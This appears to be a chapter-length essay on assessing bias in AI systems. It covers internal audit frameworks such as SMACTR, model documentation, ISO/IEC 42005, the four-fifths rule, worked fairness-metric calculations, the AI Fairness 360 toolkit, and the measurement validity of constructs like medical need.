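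The example published by Raji and colleagues reverses the skin-colour figures for CelebA. They write that 14.2 per cent of the faces are lighter-skinned and 85.8 per cent darker-skinned, but their source, the IBM paper *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), lists 14.2 per cent as darker and 85.8 per cent as lighter. A team that relied on the reversed figures would collect more light-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse. The other figures match, with about 58 per cent of the faces female and about 78 per cent belonging to people aged 45 or under. Merler and colleagues add that researchers classified skin colour by different methods in different datasets, so the percentages for CelebA are not strictly comparable with those for other datasets.

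The auditors then test the detector with images chosen to confuse it. In the example, they find that it works less well for underrepresented groups, though Raji and colleagues give no figures. This puts the fairness principle at risk. Privacy is also at risk because the booth handles images of faces.

In the reflection stage, the auditors and engineers agree on a plan. The engineers could retrain the detector with more faces from the underrepresented groups. They could present a smile as a good pose for a photograph and make no claim about emotion. They could also leave the automatic trigger off until the customer turns it on, and tell customers how the company stores their pictures. After these changes, Company X could approve the booth.

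The trigger setting is the most useful of these changes. More training data doesn't help a customer who doesn't smile, but if the trigger is off by default and the booth still has a button, she can use the booth like anyone else. An engineer who saw just the accuracy figures would probably have only retrained the model.

The auditors put all the documents in a design history file. US law requires makers of medical devices to keep such a file, recording the design, reviews and changes at every stage. Years later, someone could use Company X's file to reconstruct who knew about the skew in the data and what they decided. A careful reader could also trace the skin-colour figures back to their source and find the error.

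### Turning failures into priorities

In the testing stage, the auditors rank each risk as high, mid or low by combining the likelihood of the failure with its severity. They take the likelihood from the tests, and the severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews. Failures that are both likely and dangerous come first. Raji and colleagues give no rule for a failure that is likely but mild, or rare but terrible. With ratings made up for illustration, a team might fill in the chart like this:

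| Failure | Likelihood | Severity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booth takes a picture a moment too late | Low | Low | Low |
| The booth ignores the smiles of darker-skinned customers | High | Low | Mid |
| An intruder copies the stored face images | Low | High | Mid |
| A child-welfare tool wrongly flags poor families | High | High | High |

The result depends heavily on which group's likelihood of failure the team enters. Suppose 1,000 people use the booth, 900 with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin, and it misses the smiles of 1 per cent of the lighter-skinned customers and 20 per cent of the darker-skinned customers. It fails for 29 people, or 2.9 per cent. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) describes a scale of failure frequency whose top category, "failures inevitable", starts at 5 per cent. The overall rate is below that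 threshold, but the rate for darker-skinned customers is four times the threshold. For a bias assessment, the team has to estimate the likelihood separately for each group.

Adversarial testers deliberately look for rare and extreme failures, so the share of their images that fool the detector is a poor guide to how often it will fail ordinary customers. The team also needs to test the detector on a representative sample to estimate that likelihood.

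Failure analysis usually includes a score that SMACTR's risk chart lacks. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* explains that the team rates how likely a failure is to go undetected, as well as how often it occurs and how severe it is. Detection matters a great deal for bias, because a biased result is much easier to miss than an aircraft crash. A customer whom the booth ignores may assume that she did something wrong and leave, and a rejected job applicant usually has no way of knowing that a model scored her badly. I expect many bias failures would move up the list if teams scored detection too.

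Somebody then has to decide whether a gap is small enough. Raji and colleagues point out that engineers will want to know how close a classifier has to come to parity, or equal performance across groups, but they have no answer. Suppose retraining cuts the missed smiles among darker-skinned customers from 20 per cent to 6 per cent, while the figure for lighter-skinned customers stays at 1 per cent. The engineers can truthfully report that they have removed almost three-quarters of the gap, while the auditors can point out that the booth is still six times as likely to miss a darker-skinned customer's smile. If nobody set a threshold in advance, the decision may well depend on the launch date.

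Safety engineers usually define a level of risk below which they tolerate a failure, and Raji and colleagues think people working on AI ethics could develop something similar. They would first have to agree on a fairness metric, which is difficult. Even then, a parity threshold would not help the customers who don't smile, because the detector classifies them correctly.

According to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, the failure analysis relies on the experts' knowledge and, because it works upwards from individual parts, cannot detect complex failures of a whole system. One such failure would be an applicant who is denied an interview at every retailer because they all bought the same CV screener.

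There is also little evidence about how well the method works for bias. In 2020 Raji and colleagues knew of no one who had used it to examine ethical risks in AI products at full scale. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reported several proposals for using it on social and ethical risks, but no study of what machine-learning practitioners thought of doing so.

### When the answer may be to cancel

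Company X's other imaginary client wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse, much like the software in Allegheny County. The auditors follow the same five stages, but the stakes are much higher. In scoping, they find that a bad model could contribute to a child's death or to the separation of a family. In mapping, they list two main failures: a false positive, which adds work for an overstretched office and may break up a family that could have recovered, and a false negative, which leaves a child in danger.

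The auditors test the model on invented family profiles, varying details associated with race or poverty to see whether the model has learned to treat those details as signs of abuse. They also note that the tool uses children's records, which are especially sensitive.

With the same model, the office can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If it investigates families with lower scores, it finds more children in danger but also investigates more harmless families. Raji and colleagues consider the choice between these errors a question of values, which auditors cannot answer until the organisation has stated what it values. Neither retraining the model nor adding an opt-in button avoids that question, and a family can hardly opt out of an abuse investigation. The researchers conclude that Company X might stall or cancel the project while it looks further into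 the ethics of the tool and whether its team can make the repairs.

Cancelling the project could still do harm, because the caseworkers' own errors may fall more heavily on some groups. Here too, the auditors need to compare the project with what would happen without it.

A recommendation to cancel would also put the auditors in an awkward position, because their employer would lose a client. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit". They want auditors to stay mindful of their own biases and the company's, so that the audit doesn't turn into reputation management. This seems a weak remedy, because Schwartz and colleagues warn that being aware of such biases does not bring them under control. Raji and colleagues make a better point about finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals, where internal audits help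 to control risk but are only one part of a larger system of checks.

An outside auditor is more independent but sees less, and often arrives after the product has hurt someone. Raji and colleagues hope that outsiders will be able to use the records that internal auditors create, but that depends on the company handing them over. Both cases in the paper are invented, so it can show how SMACTR is supposed to work but not whether a real company would cancel anything because of it.

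### Carrying results from one team to the next

Most people who act on an assessment did not carry it out. The engineer who builds a smile detector into a booth may work in a different department or company from the person who trained it. If the auditors don't share their results, she won't learn that the detector works badly for some customers.

Model cards and datasheets are meant to prevent this. A model card records a model's purpose and its developer's assumptions, along with the data and any measured gaps between groups. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for released models, but Raji and colleagues find them just as useful inside a company, where one team's model often becomes a hidden part of another team's software. A datasheet does the same for a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues took the idea from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet listing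 its test results and recommended uses. A dataset's sheet covers how the data was collected, whether the collection had an ethical review, and whether the data concerns people.

IBM's FactSheets cover a whole AI service, which may contain many models. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) argue in *FactSheets* that safe components can add up to an unsafe system. For example, a service may use one model to recognise speech and another to translate it. The translation model may work equally well for everybody when it receives clean text. But if the speech recogniser garbles one regional accent, speakers with that accent will get bad translations, and the customer may find no warning about the combination in either model's documentation.

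Arnold and colleagues modelled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier does the testing. The researchers saw a risk that a supplier would choose metrics and test conditions that made its service look good, so they wanted the industry to standardise both and to report results separately for groups such as age bands and genders. They hoped this would make what they called the "onerous requirement" of third-party testing unnecessary, because customers could reproduce the results themselves. A large bank might do that, but a small employer probably wouldn't have the data or the staff.

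*A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes how IBM researchers wrote FactSheets for nearly two dozen models. They found that no single template suited every model, because readers need different information. In their account of model development inside a company, a business owner requests a model and can set conditions, including a threshold for bias. A data scientist builds the model, and a validator, who should be independent, tests it, perhaps on different data. An operations engineer monitors it after release.

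This makes the business owner responsible for setting the number that SMACTR lacks. The business owner wants the model finished, and so has an incentive to choose a lenient number.

To design the template, Richards and colleagues interview the people who will fill it in and the people who will read it, starting with a half-hour interview with one person in each role. They ask a validator what decisions she makes and what she needs to know to make them. They ask a data scientist what she did while building the model that nobody else knows about. This last question is useful because it would give an engineer who had built a fairer version of the CV screener and then dropped it an occasion to mention it. The team then drafts a template, tries it out, and has the real producers complete it and the real readers judge the result. The working roles they describe are all inside the company, so a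 rejected applicant would have no say in what the FactSheet covers.

IBM has since built the idea into its commercial software. IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance* describes a typical sequence that runs from a model owner to a developer, a validator and an operations engineer, with a risk officer who "might review and approve" the model before it goes into use.

### When the model has no fixed purpose

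SMACTR begins with a product and a known use, but a general-purpose language model has neither. Suppose the retail chain replaces its custom CV screener with a prompt telling a general-purpose model to score each CV out of 100. The model's developer may not know the chain exists. The chain knows the jobs and the applicants, but it can't inspect the training data.

IBM's watsonx.governance records different information for conventional machine-learning models and for prompts. A conventional model's factsheet includes the training data and details of the model's creation. For a prompt, IBM lists the prompt itself, its settings, the latest evaluation, and the name and provider of the underlying model. The validator would therefore see the provider's name instead of the training data.

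Google assesses risks twice. According to its *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), staff first assess the model, documenting the benefits and harms of various potential uses with the help of academic literature, outside experts and in-house research. They assess the risks again when a team builds the model into a product, because they may be different there. Google's 2026 progress report still describes separate launch forums for models and for applications. This arrangement is sensible when one company builds both the model and the product. When the product belongs to a customer, the customer has to do the second assessment and may not have the staff for it.

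BSA wants developers to give deployers enough documentation to perform their own impact assessments, and deployers to read it before they use the system. A developer can also forbid risky uses in the licence or design the product so that misuse is harder. But BSA's 2021 rule that the developer bears most of the responsibility for a fixed model fits a general-purpose model badly, because a deployer may receive the same model as every other customer and still create bias through its own prompt or cut-off score.

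The most important recent guidance is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), an international standard usually known by its number, 42005. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published it in May 2025 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It covers all effects on individuals, groups and societies, not only bias. According to the law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, organisations can follow the standard without being certified.

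Under the standard, each organisation states its own role. In the final draft, from January 2025, ISO/IEC gives data provider, model provider, service provider and product provider as examples, and allows an assessment to cover either a whole system or one component. It recommends that an organisation consider a single assessment where several AI systems are connected. That leaves room for the developer and the chain each to assess their own part and for nobody to assess the combination. Putting this guidance together with Google's and BSA's, they could divide the work as follows:

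| Task | Model developer | Retail chain |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lists likely uses, including hiring, and forbids some | Defines the jobs, the prompt and the cut-off |
| Training data | Checks it and describes its gaps | Relies on the developer's description |
| Bias tests | Compares groups on common tasks | Tests its own prompt on CVs like those it receives |
| Mitigation | Retrains the model or adds safeguards | Changes the prompt or the cut-off, adds human review, or stops using the model |
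| Updates | Gives notice and publishes new results | Repeats its tests before switching |

The chain's tests are the most important part of this table for applicants. A developer can show that its model scores men and women alike on sample CVs, but their scores can still differ once the chain adds an instruction to prefer people with unbroken work histories. Only the chain can test for this before the prompt goes into use, because no one else has the prompt.

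ISO/IEC lets organisations use a short assessment to decide whether a system needs a full one, as IBM proposed in 2020, but ISO/IEC's final draft also has them write down what counts as high-risk. This at least gives a reviewer something to check the decision against. CMS reports that organisations should also set thresholds for sensitive uses to determine which projects get extra scrutiny, and specify who signs off an assessment and when it needs outside validation. The chain would still have to decide for itself how large a gap between men and women it will accept.

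Updates are the hardest part to manage. A developer may replace a general-purpose model several times a year, and each replacement can outdate the chain's assessment. Raji and colleagues cite a principle from software engineering, "Change Anything Change Everything", which holds that the parts of a machine-learning model are so entangled that engineers can't improve one in isolation. A developer that improves a model's ability to write code may also change how it scores CVs, without intending to or noticing.

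In the final draft, ISO/IEC recommends considering a new assessment when the data, performance, users or intended use change, and carrying it out before the change takes effect. The chain can't assess a new model in time if its supplier swaps it in without notice. It needs a contract that guarantees notice and lets it keep the old version for a while. It also needs to keep its old results and have a fixed set of test CVs to run through both versions. IBM notes that its factsheet records only the most recent activity in each category, so a validator who looked only at the latest evaluation could see the current gap but not whether the last update had widened it.

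## Comparing outcomes between groups

The test that a validator repeats after each update usually compares how often each group gets the favourable result. This comparison is the most common evidence in a bias assessment, partly because it requires only the model's decisions and a record of each person's group. Engineers borrowed it from US employment law, along with a threshold of 0.8 that has less legal weight than many of them think.

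### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much bearing on job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as covering the consequences of a hiring practice as well as the motive. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to this line of law, recounts that four federal agencies wrote joint guidelines for employers in 1978.

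Those guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. According to *Information on impact* (2010), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, also called disparate impact. The groups are defined by race, sex or ethnicity. Suppose an employer hires 60 per cent of white applicants, 51 per cent of Black applicants, 48 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 45 per cent of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other rates by 60 gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule flags only the rate for American Indian applicants.

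This example comes from the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification (Questions and Answers)*, where the agencies call the rule a "rule of thumb", not a legal definition. They meant it as a simple way to focus on serious gaps, and they allow exceptions in both directions. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but four hires are too few to show anything. If an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, and this lets through 96 per cent of white applicants and 90 per cent of Hispanic applicants, the ratio of 0.94 satisfies the rule. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from a large national sample and the policy disqualifies Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often as white ones.

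If a hiring practice clearly fails the four-fifths rule, the employer can still argue that it is related to the job and necessary to the business. The applicant can respond that an equally effective alternative would do less harm. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, write that courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the 0.8 threshold.

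The agencies also look first at the whole hiring process, and usually don't examine the separate steps if the final numbers pass. This approach is a bad fit for a CV screener, because an employer could reject too many women at screening, favour women at interview and still end up with an acceptable ratio. That would not help the women already rejected at screening.

### One screen, several answers

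Assessors mostly report three measures. In these formulas, A is the group that may be worse off and B is the comparison group.

| Measure | Formula | Value if the groups fare equally |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | (selected in A ÷ applicants in A) ÷ (selected in B ÷ applicants in B) | 1 |
| Difference in selection rates | (selected in A ÷ applicants in A) − (selected in B ÷ applicants in B) | 0 |
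| Difference in true positive rates | (qualified and selected in A ÷ qualified in A) − (qualified and selected in B ÷ qualified in B) | 0 |

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to the retail chain, and the screener passes 100 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 50 and 42 per cent. The difference is 8 percentage points and the ratio is 0.84, so the screen clears the four-fifths line. The result changes when someone splits the women by age:

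| Group | Applicants | Pass | Selection rate | Ratio to all men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Women under 40 | 60 | 33 | 55% | 1.10 |
| Women 40 or over | 40 | 9 | 22.5% | 0.45 |

Younger women do slightly better than men, and their success hides how badly older women do.

Forty older women is a small sample, so the team should estimate how far chance could have moved the result. The standard error of a selection rate p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.225 × 0.775/40), or 6.6 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of the observed rate gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 35 per cent. The older women's true rate is therefore very uncertain, but even at 35 per cent it would be only 0.70 times the men's rate.

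The overall gap of 8 points between men and women is much weaker evidence. If the screener treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, it would very rarely occur by chance. Under the 1978 guidelines, the agencies could then count even a ratio of 0.84 as adverse impact, if they also considered the gap large enough to matter in practice.

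The table leaves out older men, so readers can't tell whether the bias is mainly about age or specific to older women. If 80 of the men are 40 or over and only 20 of them pass, older men do almost as badly as older women, and the main problem is age. If 40 of the 80 pass, the screener disadvantages older women in particular, which could happen if it penalised long career breaks.

This second kind of bias is called intersectional because it affects people who belong to two groups at once. The agencies' guidance doesn't require employers to look for it, on the grounds that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The guidelines don't cover age, but the same arithmetic could hide bias against Black women if better results for white women and Black men raise the overall rates for women and for Black people. The Gender Shades study found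 that face-analysis software had its highest error rates for darker-skinned women.

A team can't reliably test every combination of groups. The guidelines call for records on two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups, which makes ten combinations. Adding two age bands and disability status makes 40, so 300 applicants would average seven or eight per combination. A team that ran 40 tests at the usual 5 per cent level would also expect about two false alarms even if the screener were perfectly fair.

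In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that auditors who compare a single number with a fixed threshold raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. He proposes tests that adapt to the size of the group and include a range of results for which the auditor reports that there is too little data to decide. This seems right, and more honest than reporting a pass. The agencies' older advice is to gather evidence over a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. A software company that sells one screener to several retailers could do this quite easily. A team can also reduce false alarms by naming a few subgroups in advance for a stated reason, such as older women when the model uses career gaps.

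Selection rates also don't account for whether applicants were qualified. Suppose a reliable check shows that 120 of the men and 60 of the women are qualified, and that 90 of those men and 36 of those women pass the screen. The true positive rate, the share of qualified people who pass, is 75 per cent for men and 60 per cent for women, so the screen wrongly rejects 25 per cent of qualified men and 40 per cent of qualified women. It passed the four-fifths test despite this 15-point gap, partly because it also passes six of the 40 unqualified women, which raises the women's selection rate but not their true positive rate.

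### Why the measures conflict

In this example the team could satisfy every measure at once, because 60 per cent of both the men and the women are qualified. If the screener passed 45 of the 60 qualified women and five of the 40 unqualified ones, the women's figures would match the men's on selection rate, both error rates and the share of passes that go to qualified people. The original gap is therefore a fault in the screener, and closing it would not require giving up another kind of fairness.

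The real conflict begins when the groups differ in the share who are qualified. A group's selection rate follows from three numbers:

selection rate = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

Here q is the share of the group who are qualified, TPR is the true positive rate, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people who pass. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of q, their selection rates must differ, unless TPR equals FPR. A screener with equal TPR and FPR passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so the chain would do just as well by selecting people at random.

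In a hypothetical applicant pool, 120 of 200 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified. The screener is even-handed in that it passes 75 per cent of qualified people and 10 per cent of unqualified people of either sex. Overall, though, it passes 98 men (49 per cent) and 36 women (36 per cent), and the ratio of these rates, 0.73, fails the four-fifths test. Among those who pass, 92 per cent of the men are qualified but only 83 per cent of the women. To match the men's selection rate, the screener would have to pass 13 more women. It rejected only ten qualified women, so even if it passed all of them, it would also have to pass three unqualified women. The women's true positive rate would then be 100 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the men.

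In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) cite a 2017 paper in which Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Bellamy and colleagues also point to a public dispute between the news organisation ProPublica and the company Northpointe over software that predicts reoffending. They consider the dispute fundamentally a disagreement about the right metric.

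The choice of measure depends on which error does the harm. For a CV screener, the obvious harm is rejecting a qualified applicant, which favours comparing true positive rates. But that comparison relies on a sound judgement of who is qualified. If store managers made that judgement and underrated women, the team could equalise the true positive rates and still preserve the managers' bias. Calculating selection rates doesn't require a judgement of who is qualified, which is a good reason to report both measures.

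### AI Fairness 360

A team could do these sums in a spreadsheet. IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit, in 2018 to make the work routine and let engineers try out corrections. In *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2018) reported that Google had shown a similar tool a week before a related bias-checking service launched on IBM's cloud, and that no outside organisation had formally reviewed any of the new tools.

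The user of AI Fairness 360 loads a table of cases and specifies which column holds the protected characteristic, which group counts as privileged and which outcome is favourable. The toolkit then computes its metrics. The first version had 71, including the three above. The toolkit can also apply one of nine correction algorithms to the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs, then recompute the metrics.

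One of the simplest corrections is reweighing, in which some training examples count for more than others. The 300 decisions in the worked example can serve as training data, with "passed" as the favourable label. If sex and outcome were unrelated, about 47.3 of the 100 women would be expected to pass, but only 42 did. Each woman who passed therefore gets a weight of 47.3 ÷ 42, or about 1.13, and each woman who failed gets about 0.91. Men who passed get a weight below 1, and men who failed get a weight above 1. In the weighted data, men and women both have a pass rate of about 47 per cent.

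But the weighted rate for women aged 40 or over is still only about 26 per cent. Reweighing by sex alone increases the weight of all successful women equally, and most of them are young. An engineer could therefore report a perfect ratio of 1.00 on the corrected data while doing very little for older women.

Bellamy and colleagues tested the corrections on three standard datasets, about income, credit and reoffending, and averaged each result over 25 random splits of the data. Reweighing improved the fairness metrics while reducing accuracy only slightly. A method that changes decisions near the cut-off improved the metrics a good deal but made the model noticeably less accurate, and two methods meant to equalise error rates had little effect. Fairness varied far more between splits than accuracy did, especially in the credit data, which had only 1,000 cases. A team that runs its bias test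 only once could therefore easily mistake chance variation for improvement.

Some metrics can mislead even when the software computes them correctly. The "average odds difference" is the mean of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. In the worked example, the selection rate for qualified women is 15 points lower than for qualified men, while the rate for unqualified women is 2.5 points higher than for unqualified men. These gaps partly cancel, leaving an average gap of 6.25 points against women. That looks fairly mild, but qualified women don't benefit when unqualified women are selected.

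Users of the toolkit must choose the groups and the right metric themselves, and decide whether the labels can be trusted. Early users of IBM's online demonstration had to select a dataset, one or two protected characteristics and up to five metrics, and they found this overwhelming even when they knew AI well. IBM simplified the demonstration, but a real assessment still requires those choices. Bellamy and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics, which concern who receives which benefits, do not capture the full scope of fairness.

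The toolkit also helped to spread the 0.8 threshold beyond employment. Its tutorial on medical spending treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, though the 1978 rule has nothing to do with medicine. Watkins and colleagues found that six of the seven tools they examined suggested the 80 per cent threshold. The exception was Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. The researchers also found a data scientist who saw no threshold in Fairlearn and took one from AI Fairness 360. Another tool, Aequitas, applies the same range of 0.8 to 1.25 to error rates. The true positive rates of 60 and 75 per cent in the worked example would just pass by that standard, since their ratio is 0.80.

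Watkins and colleagues object most to calling this ratio "disparate impact", because users may believe they have checked whether they are breaking the law. They also note that the version in the computer-science literature divides by the rate of the majority group, whereas the 1978 rule divides by the rate of the most successful group. In the worked example, older women's rate is 0.45 times that of men but only 0.41 times that of younger women, who had the highest rate.

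The toolkit joined a Linux Foundation body for open-source AI in 2020 (LF AI, 2020). Development has since slowed. In February 2025, RepositoryStats, which tracks software projects, listed the latest release as April 2024, and a mid-2026 page from Ecosyste.ms shows no change to the code for over a year. The toolkit's calculations are still valid, but IBM built it for tables with one yes-or-no outcome per person, so a team that uses a language model to score CVs first has to turn its results into such a table.

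### The groups that nobody chose

In a November 2022 IBM paper on standards for bias auditing, four IBM staff members, including Francesca Rossi, the company's global leader for AI ethics, argue that the choice of groups determines what an auditor can find. An auditor first selects the protected characteristics, then divides each into classes, then decides which data points represent each class. The auditor cannot detect bias against a class left out of the comparison.

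Their example concerns age. US law protects workers from the age of 40, so an auditor may well compare people over 40 with people under 40. That makes sense for hiring. But if the system serves the general public, it could treat children under 12 badly, and the results for everyone else under 40 would conceal it. Broad groups also conceal the results for older women in the worked example, but there the auditor has to group people by two characteristics at once to see them.

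The paper warns that an audit can miss bias against the people it leaves out, and that a passing result can then create confidence that the system treats those people fairly too. The second danger is arguably worse, because a chain with a ratio of 0.84 on file may stop looking for bias, whereas without an audit it would at least know that it hadn't checked.

IBM's main remedy is for auditors to state in every report which characteristics and classes they used and the assumptions behind them. This would take little effort and help a great deal. The chain would have to report that it compared all men with all women without splitting either group by age, and readers could then ask why. But the proposal would be stronger if auditors also had to list the groupings they tried and dropped. Otherwise a company could test several ways of dividing its applicants and publish only the most flattering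 one, while still describing that grouping accurately.

IBM also wants clearer guidance, because laws differ on which groups to compare. New York City's bias-audit law covers sex, race and ethnicity, while proposals elsewhere add characteristics such as family status and source of income. IBM expects some developers to avoid testing altogether where guidance is unclear. It recommends flexible tools that auditors can adapt to local law and customs, since the important division may be race in one country and ethnicity in another, and it criticises toolkits with a fixed list of classes. But flexibility also gives the company under audit more room to choose, so it is safe only if the company has to explain its choices.

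According to the paper, audit tools usually look for harm to an at-risk group by comparing it with a reference group that the auditor assumes to be safe. A correction could then disadvantage the reference group without anyone noticing. The 1978 method partly avoids this problem because it uses whichever group has the highest rate as the standard.

### Missing, guessed and disputed data

All of these comparisons require the team to know each applicant's group, and often it doesn't. IBM notes that some countries restrict collecting this data because of past inequities, and that developers may leave it out for fear of introducing bias. Without the data, the model can still use proxies for group membership, but the team can't measure the effect on each group.

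The 1978 guidelines deal with this by giving employers a reason to keep records. They say employers should record sex, race and ethnicity, with safeguards against misuse, though those with many applicants may keep records on only a sample. If an employer has no records and employs unusually few people from some group, the agencies may infer that its selection process has an adverse impact. This incentive is sensible but works only as long as somebody enforces it. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to file reports on the make-up of their workforces, which would remove one way of noticing that an employer has unusually few people from some group.

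A chain can also ask applicants to volunteer their sex, age and ethnicity, and keep the answers away from recruiters and the model. If older women decline more often than others, perhaps because they expect discrimination, the data will underrepresent the group that most needs attention. The team should at least compare the selection rates of applicants who answered and those who didn't.

An analyst can also infer the missing characteristic. The correlations that make a postcode a proxy for race also let her guess race from a postcode, and first names are a fair guide to sex. Guessing usually makes the gap look smaller. Suppose she guesses sex from first names and mislabels one in ten women as men and one in ten men as women. The "women" in her data are then 90 women and 20 men, and the "men" are 180 men and ten women. If her mistakes are unrelated to who passes, she will find selection rates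 of about 43.5 and 49.6 per cent, and the ratio will rise from 0.84 to 0.88 though the screener hasn't changed. If some applicants have stated their sex, she can check her guesses against their answers and correct for the error. Guesses are also more defensible for estimating a group's rate than for labelling an individual, who may never learn of the label or be able to correct it.

The categories themselves are sometimes disputed. Many people reject the idea that gender is binary, and scholars describe race as a social construct that can't be reduced to a single data point. IBM acknowledges both debates and leaves the choice of categories to local law, judgement and open reporting. The 1978 guidelines put Asian and Pacific Islander applicants in one group, so the group's average could hide a low rate for one nationality. The ratio in the computer-science literature combines groups even more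 broadly. Watkins and colleagues criticise its definition for allowing a characteristic only two values, which lumps separate racial groups together.

Finer categories describe people better but leave fewer of them in each group. If three of the 300 applicants are non-binary and none passes, their selection rate is zero, but that would happen about 15 per cent of the time even if each had the same 47 per cent chance of passing as everyone else. A rate based on three people is too unreliable to show bias by itself, so someone needs to read their CVs.

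### The legal risk of a correction

IBM warns that a developer who uses protected data to correct a model may commit disparate treatment, particularly in hiring. Some of the corrections in AI Fairness 360 carry this risk. When scores fall close to the cut-off, one of them gives the favourable outcome to people from the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable outcome to people from the privileged group. In the chain's screener, two applicants with the same score could get different results because one is a woman.

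The leading US case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), concerns a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. White candidates did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that throwing out the results was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

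One answer is to use protected data only for measuring, make any changes before the model scores real applicants, and apply them to everyone equally. The chain could stop penalizing any applicant for career gaps. The Office of Legal Counsel is stricter, at least about race. It argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company that accepts this view would need a different reason for the change, such as evidence, which it should have anyway, that career gaps do not predict job performance.

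The same opinion, issued on 9 June 2026, concluded that the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional because they push employers into decisions based on race. It would count a statistical gap only where the gap strongly suggests intent, and would presume that selection procedures are related to the job. That presumption is hard to justify for a model whose developer may not know why it ranks one CV above another. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues nearly the opposite. She thinks the old legal test of whether a screening device measures what the job requires is one of the few existing protections against automated systems that reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain.

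The opinion does not change the statute, and according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, it binds only the EEOC. But the agencies are withdrawing the guidelines one by one. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from federal hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* reports that the version for federal contractors lapsed on 26 October. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

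The Office of Legal Counsel would also require anyone who sues to produce evidence of an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. For an AI system, that evidence is most likely to be in the developer's own test records, where an engineer may have noted that a version without the career-gap penalty worked just as well. A cautious company lawyer could conclude that engineers should not run such tests or write down the results.

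## Whether the numbers measure the harm

Even if the screener's error rates are the same for men and women, the engineers may have measured the wrong thing, because the store managers' past decisions are a poor guide to who is qualified.

Social scientists faced this problem long before AI, because they can't directly observe much of what they study, such as intelligence or social class. They call such a thing a construct and have developed ways to check whether a measurement captures it.

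### From a concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe four levels of measurement, adapted from Robert Adcock and David Collier. For medical need, the background concept is everything people might mean by the term, including pain, disability, the risk of dying and the chance that treatment would help. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, the systematized concept, such as the number of long-term illnesses a patient will have next year. They then build a measurement instrument, for instance a set of rules for counting diagnoses in hospital records, and apply it to a patient to get the measurement, such as four illnesses.

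Each step leaves something out. This definition excludes pain, and the counting rules miss any illness that no doctor has diagnosed. Wallach and colleagues want teams to settle the definition before building the instrument, because patients and other outsiders can argue about a definition far more easily than about code. Their example is a measure of text that demeans social groups. A disabled person might point out that the definition should cover calling disabled people "inspirational".

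Researchers then check reliability, which is whether repeating the measurement gives much the same result. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) cites a model meant to measure how much teachers add to their pupils' progress. It gave a respected New York teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. But a reliable measure can still be wrong, like bathroom scales that always add five kilos.

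Validity is harder to check. In the best-known example in AI, which concerns medical need, nobody has a list of patients' true needs to compare with the measurements, so researchers have to gather indirect evidence.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

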